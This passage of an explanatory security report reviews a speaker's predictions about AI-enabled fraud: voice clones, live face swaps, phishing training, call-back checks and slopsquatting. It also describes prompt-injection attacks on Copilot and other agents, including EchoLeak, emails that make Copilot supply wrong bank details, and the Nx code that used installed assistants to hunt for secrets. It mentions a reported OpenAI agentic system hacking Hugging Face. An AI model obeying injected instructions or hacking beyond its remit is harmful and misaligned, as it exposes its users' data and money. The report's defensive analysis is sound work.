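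A scammer can get around this by keeping the clone short. In May 2026, a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Arshad reports that Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and apologizing before the man cut the voice off and took over. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. As in Hong Kong, a brief fake made a human criminal credible. It isn't certain that the voice was a clone, because police were still investigating and a stranger's sobbing might also have fooled a terrified parent. Arshad cites a Gallup survey about 2025 in which 12 percent of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, though some victims may not have noticed its use.

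Better fakes also make people doubt real recordings, as Hutchens had feared when he discussed Gabon. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Players were about as good at recognizing fakes as before, but their accuracy on real speech had dropped from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The two games used different recordings, which may account for part of the drop. But Lavan and colleagues found a similar effect with identical recordings. Listeners judged 81 percent of the human voices to be human when these were played alongside the invented AI voices, but only 62 percent when they were played alongside clones.

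### Voice and face as proof of identity

Hutchens also warned CyberArk's listeners about biometrics, which prove identity by physical features rather than by something a person knows, such as a password, or has, such as a token. He said biometrics had always been the "Rolls Royce of authentication", because a thief can steal a token but has trouble copying a face. But he expected that AI might "very soon" crack voice authentication and could also compromise face recognition. He also mentioned research that recreated fingerprints from the sound of a finger moving across a touchscreen, but did not name the study or say how often it worked.

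Criminals were already using faked faces before Hutchens's warning. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people over a scheme that used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans, involving HK$200,000. The scheme had started in September 2022, more than a year and a half before the interview. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes how an attacker can swap faces live with one public photo and a consumer graphics card, and feed the result into a video call in place of the camera's picture. Because a person is still behind the false face, it can be used to answer questions, unlike the videos in Hong Kong.

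These attacks work against remote checks, where the attacker controls the camera. They don't show that someone can unlock a stolen phone with a video of its owner, so Hutchens's warning about "facial recognition" in general was too broad.

There is less direct evidence on voice logins. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that the automatic speaker identification used in forensic laboratories performs substantially worse on cloned voices, but comparing a suspect's recordings is a different task from checking a bank's caller. Informally treating a voice as proof of identity is probably a bigger weakness. An employee who recognizes the boss's voice on the phone and makes a payment has carried out a biometric check without any of a bank's safeguards, and the boss can't change their voice as they could a stolen password.

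## Advice to organizations, and the turn to attacks through their own AI tools, 2024 to 2026

If people can't trust their eyes and ears to expose a fake caller, they need other defenses. Hutchens gave his fullest advice on these to CyberArk in April 2024. Both companies in the conversation had a commercial interest in the subject. CyberArk sells software that controls who can log in to what, and Trace3 advises customers on security products. Trace3's *From the Floor of Startup City* describes its innovation team's week of talking to security startup founders during the 2025 Black Hat security conference. Hutchens's advice included free measures as well as ones that would lead a company to buy something.

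### Training staff and checking payments

Hutchens complained that many companies only sent staff fake phishing emails to see who clicked, and that others made staff click through a course once a year for "a nice certificate". He wanted training to explain what machines can now do and to teach staff to question a message's origin and purpose. Teaching people to "spot the glitch" creates a false sense of security, according to the notes to The FAIK Files' *Attack Your Company with Deepfakes (feat. Jason Thatcher of Breacher.ai)*, an interview with a man who tests companies with deepfakes.

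A large field trial suggests that better training is unlikely to solve the problem. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees who received training after clicking failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than an untrained group. Those who had recently taken the annual course did no better than the rest. The content of the email mattered far more, with about 2 percent clicking a link to update their Outlook password and 31 percent clicking one about a change to the vacation policy.

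A drop of 1.7 percentage points prevents 17 failures for every 1,000 employees who receive a phishing email. If the bait is as good as the vacation notice, about 300 of them still click, and an attacker may need only one. The trial supports Hutchens's complaint, since it tested the two kinds of training he criticized. But it casts doubt on his remedy, because the researchers tried several kinds of content and none made much difference. His two questions would not have helped much against the vacation notice, which seemed to come from the employer and made no unusual request. They should work better against a request for money or a password.

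A company can also protect a payment when the employee believes the caller, by using a call-back check. The employee hangs up and calls the person the caller claimed to be, on a number the company already had. DefendEdge's *Deepfakes (Voice and Video)*, a security vendor's guide, recommends this check before any sensitive decision in an online meeting, along with agreed challenge phrases and a ban on approvals by voicemail. The FBI advises companies to confirm any change of account number or payment procedure with the person who asked for it. In December 2024 it also advised families to agree on a secret word, and anyone who gets a suspicious call to hang up and call the organization back.

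The FBI's advice is sensible, though it includes no measurement of how often these checks stop fraud. In one encouraging case, in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A question like that needs no preparation, unlike a code word, which works only if both people remember it under stress.

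Requiring two people to approve a payment helps only if each checks separately. Suppose a fake request fools any one approver 20 percent of the time. It fools both 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if they check independently, but still 20 percent of the time if the second trusts the first. In the Hong Kong fraud, a second approver who joined the same fake video call might well have believed it too. A call to the finance chief's usual number would have been a much better test.

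Hutchens did not mention call-backs, payment approvals or code words in either the CyberArk interview or the one from April 2023. This is a serious gap, especially in the CyberArk interview, where he had just described how an employee wired $25 million to criminals. He said that authentication would need "creative solutions", but calling a known number is an old method that would probably have prevented the loss.

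His advice to individuals was more concrete. He ignores unknown callers and assumes the worst about unexpected emails. Patrick Sayler of the security company NetSPI also recommends letting calls go to voicemail, according to the notes to the podcast Full Tech Ahead. Hutchens assumes that criminals can already get anyone's Social Security number, so he advises people to lock their credit files at each credit bureau. A freeze, which US law has made free since 2018, stops lenders from seeing the file, which makes it hard to take out a loan in someone else's name. This would limit the damage from Hutchens's Social Security scam. It doesn't protect people if a scammer persuades them to send their own money, and ignoring unknown numbers doesn't help when the scammer fakes a familiar one.

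### More attacks and the same old weaknesses

Hutchens expected a "dramatic surge" in the number of attacks, because people with no experience could now carry them out and software could run some on its own. He therefore told companies to go back to basic security hygiene, which includes installing updates and removing unneeded access. He said major breaches often start with something simple that the company overlooked.

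*Artificial Intelligence Tactics Behind Latest Cyber Threats*, from the security company ReliaQuest, also reports that the worst weaknesses are still ordinary ones, such as poor logging and unmanaged devices. In a later ReliaQuest report, Jia found that criminals mostly use AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers using AI throughout an attack. Established defenses should still work against attacks that use familiar methods.

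These defenses may not be enough if the number of attacks grows quickly. A company that faces 1,000 attacks a year and stops 99 percent of them suffers ten successful ones. If the number rises to 10,000, the same defenses let through 100, and the company has to stop 99.9 percent to get back to ten. This is the best argument for Hutchens's other recommendation, that defenders should automate too.

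The surge is hard to measure. The FBI's complaint center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023, 860,000 in 2024 and roughly a million in 2025, a modest increase overall. But complaints come from people who noticed a crime and reported it, so attempted attacks could have grown much faster.

### Did Hutchens change his mind about AI as a defense?

In an April 2023 interview, Hutchens stressed the need for human checks on language models. A year later he told CyberArk that using the same AI as the attackers would be "critical in order to keep up". He had already expressed most of that view in the 2023 interview.

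ITSPmagazine asked Hutchens in 2023 whether the answer was to fight AI with AI, and he said that defenders would have to, to some extent. But he doubted that such tools were reliable, citing a program for detecting AI-written text that rated the US Constitution as almost certainly machine-written. He added that these detectors tended to flag good writers, so the best students were the most likely to be accused of cheating. Hutchens attributed the program to OpenAI, apparently confusing it with OpenAI's own detector, which the company withdrew that July because of its low accuracy.

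Hutchens already trusted language models with one job in security, which was summarizing the details of a security event supplied by a company. For that, a model only has to condense the data, not supply facts of its own. He called letting it take part in operational decisions a "tremendous risk". On BarCode in February 2024, he again said that summarizing supplied data is probably fine, but that asking a question without any context invites made-up answers.

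Most of the uses that Hutchens recommended in 2024 follow this rule. Security companies collect more conversations from criminal forums than their analysts can read, and a language model can pick out what matters to a particular company. On the Phillip Wylie Show, Hutchens called this the "most profound new capability" for defenders. The show's notes also mention using AI to write runbooks, the step-by-step instructions for handling an incident. That fits the rule less well, because the model has to get the steps right. Sorting is also risky, because although an analyst can check a bad summary against the original, they may never see a threat that the model wrongly discarded.

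So Hutchens's emphasis changed more than his view. In 2024 he still warned that companies' own AI systems could behave in unexpected ways, and he recommended risk frameworks for that reason. The one from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. Google's Secure AI Framework covers similar ground, and ATLAS, from the nonprofit MITRE, catalogs how attackers target AI systems at each stage. In 2023 he had pointed to model risk management, the practice by which banks and insurers examine the data and assumptions behind their financial models. All of these help a company decide what to test before it deploys a chatbot, but they do little to help an accounts clerk when a fraudster with a convincing voice phones.

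### Asking Copilot how the company pays its bills

Hutchens warned CyberArk that attackers could use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can answer employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. Attackers have long practiced "living off the land", which means using tools already present in an organization's systems so that they are harder to detect. Hutchens predicted that an intruder who got into an ordinary employee's account would first check whether the account had Copilot, and then question it. A ransomware gang would ask about backups, and someone planning wire fraud would ask how the company handles its money.

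Suppose an intruder steals a marketing employee's password at a manufacturer. The employee can't make payments, but years ago somebody shared the finance department's handbook with the whole company. The intruder asks Copilot how the firm pays suppliers and learns who changes bank details, which supplier sends a large invoice every month, and the amount above which a second person has to approve a payment. The intruder can now run the supplier scam from Hutchens's demonstrations with much better information, posing as that supplier, writing to the right clerk and keeping the sum below the limit.

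The intruder could have found the handbook without Copilot by searching through folders. Copilot saves time, and the intruder doesn't need to know what to look for, which is why Hutchens said it made existing weaknesses worse without adding new ones. The company can stop the fraud by restricting the handbook to people who need it or by noticing the odd questions. If it does neither, it can still stop the fraud by calling the supplier's usual number.

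At Black Hat in August 2024, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated that someone in control of an employee's account could use Copilot to find sensitive information and write to the employee's contacts in the employee's style. He also showed that an outsider without a stolen account could send an email that made Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a payment. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw through which a single email could make Copilot leak internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

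EchoLeak contradicts Hutchens's assurance that Copilot "doesn't introduce any new data security vulnerabilities". He had already explained the underlying problem to ITSPmagazine a year before he gave that assurance. A language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's text in the same form, so that text can override the instructions. Hutchens concluded then that hacking such systems would be closer to social engineering than to traditional hacking.

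In August 2025 criminals slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and the code used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. That October, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, warned that attackers would do the same with language models that run on the victim's own device. (The coauthor is Jack Hutchins of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, not Justin Hutchens.) By April 2026 CSO Online's *6 ways attackers abuse AI services to hack your business* (2026) was comparing the abuse of companies' AI tools to the older abuse of PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows. Hutchens was right about the general direction more than a year before the Nx attack, though none of this is a documented wire fraud planned with Copilot.

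### Watching the conversations

Hutchens proposed that companies monitor what people ask Copilot and have a language model look for signs of misuse. He said this could be a "very easy way" to find compromised accounts. The idea is good because an intruder who asks about backups and payments reveals a purpose that an ordinary login record doesn't show.

Monitoring employees' questions is not very easy, though, because innocent ones can look suspicious. An accounts clerk, for example, asks about payments all the time. In a company with 10,000 employees who each ask Copilot five questions a day, a monitoring model that wrongly flags one question in 1,000 would produce 50 false alarms a day, while the company may have only a few compromised accounts a year. The company could investigate only when there is a second warning sign, such as a login from a new place. If that sign appears in one in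 100 innocent cases and is independent of the first, the false alarms fall to one every two days. The company will miss some intruders this way, but it can investigate the alarms it gets.

Monitoring also depends on complete records. Microsoft's compliance software can log Copilot conversations, but in August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarize a document without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft had fixed the fault by then, but companies that relied on older logs could have missed the kind of document access that Hutchens wanted them to catch.

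### Agents against agents

There is little record of Hutchens's views after the CyberArk interview. The notes to CYBR.HAK.CAST don't give even a title for the 2024 HOU.SEC.CON. talk, and neither does the speaker page for the 2025 Rocky Mountain conference. According to that page, Hutchens advises on venture capital investments, another commercial interest in the field.

*Agent vs Agent* (Hutchens, 2025) was a talk scheduled for 2 April 2025 at a cybersecurity summit in San Marcos, Texas. In the short abstract, Hutchens writes that attackers and defenders both increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and that this kind of warfare "is asymmetric and favors the attackers". He promises strategies to help defenders keep up but doesn't name any. His subject has shifted from machines that talk people into things to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software.

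The asymmetry may exist partly because attackers can leave an unreliable model unsupervised, while a business can't leave even a slightly unreliable one alone, as Hutchens had argued in April 2023. An attacking agent that fails 98 times in 100 still succeeds twice, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down two servers in 100 causes real damage. Defenders also have advantages, because they can examine their own systems and fix weaknesses before anyone attacks.

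Others in the industry agree that attackers have the edge for now. Kevin Mandia, a well-known security entrepreneur, predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two" at the 2026 RSA Conference, according to AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics. Mandia now runs an AI security company, so he too has a commercial interest. Defenders are already using agents. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) mentions a product that sorts security alerts, work Hutchens thought relatively safe in 2023. But testing has not kept up, as Saxe explains in *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*. Researchers can easily check a program that labels files as malicious or harmless against known examples, but an agent is harder to test because it may spend an hour on a single investigation.

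A company's own agents can also become targets. The CYBR.HAK.CAST notes list *Living off the AI*, a SecurityWeek article by Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks, as mentioned in the episode, but don't record what Hutchens thought of it. Maor describes how instructions hidden in a document can make an agent search the company's files for secrets and send them out. He advises companies to treat agents like privileged users, give them as little access as possible, log what they do and require extra approval for payments. In September 2026, Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reported a similar warning from Dave Gerry, the head of the security company Bugcrowd. Gerry gave it after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agentic systems had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

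### Slopsquatting

The CYBR.HAK.CAST episode takes its title from slopsquatting, in which attackers register software package names that AI tools have invented. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has published malicious code under that name, a programmer who follows the recommendation installs it.

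In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this could happen by having 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of code. About 20 percent of the packages the models recommended did not exist, averaging 5 percent for commercial models and 22 percent for openly available ones. When the researchers repeated requests that had produced invented names, 43 percent of the names came back all ten times. This repetition makes the attack practical, because the attacker has to know which name to register. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best coding tools of late 2026.

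People do install such packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado registered one invented name with a harmless, empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The Chinese company Alibaba included the package in the installation instructions for one of its projects. A programmer might notice an unfamiliar name, but won't have the chance if an agent installs packages by itself. Companies can prevent this by letting their tools install only packages from an approved list.
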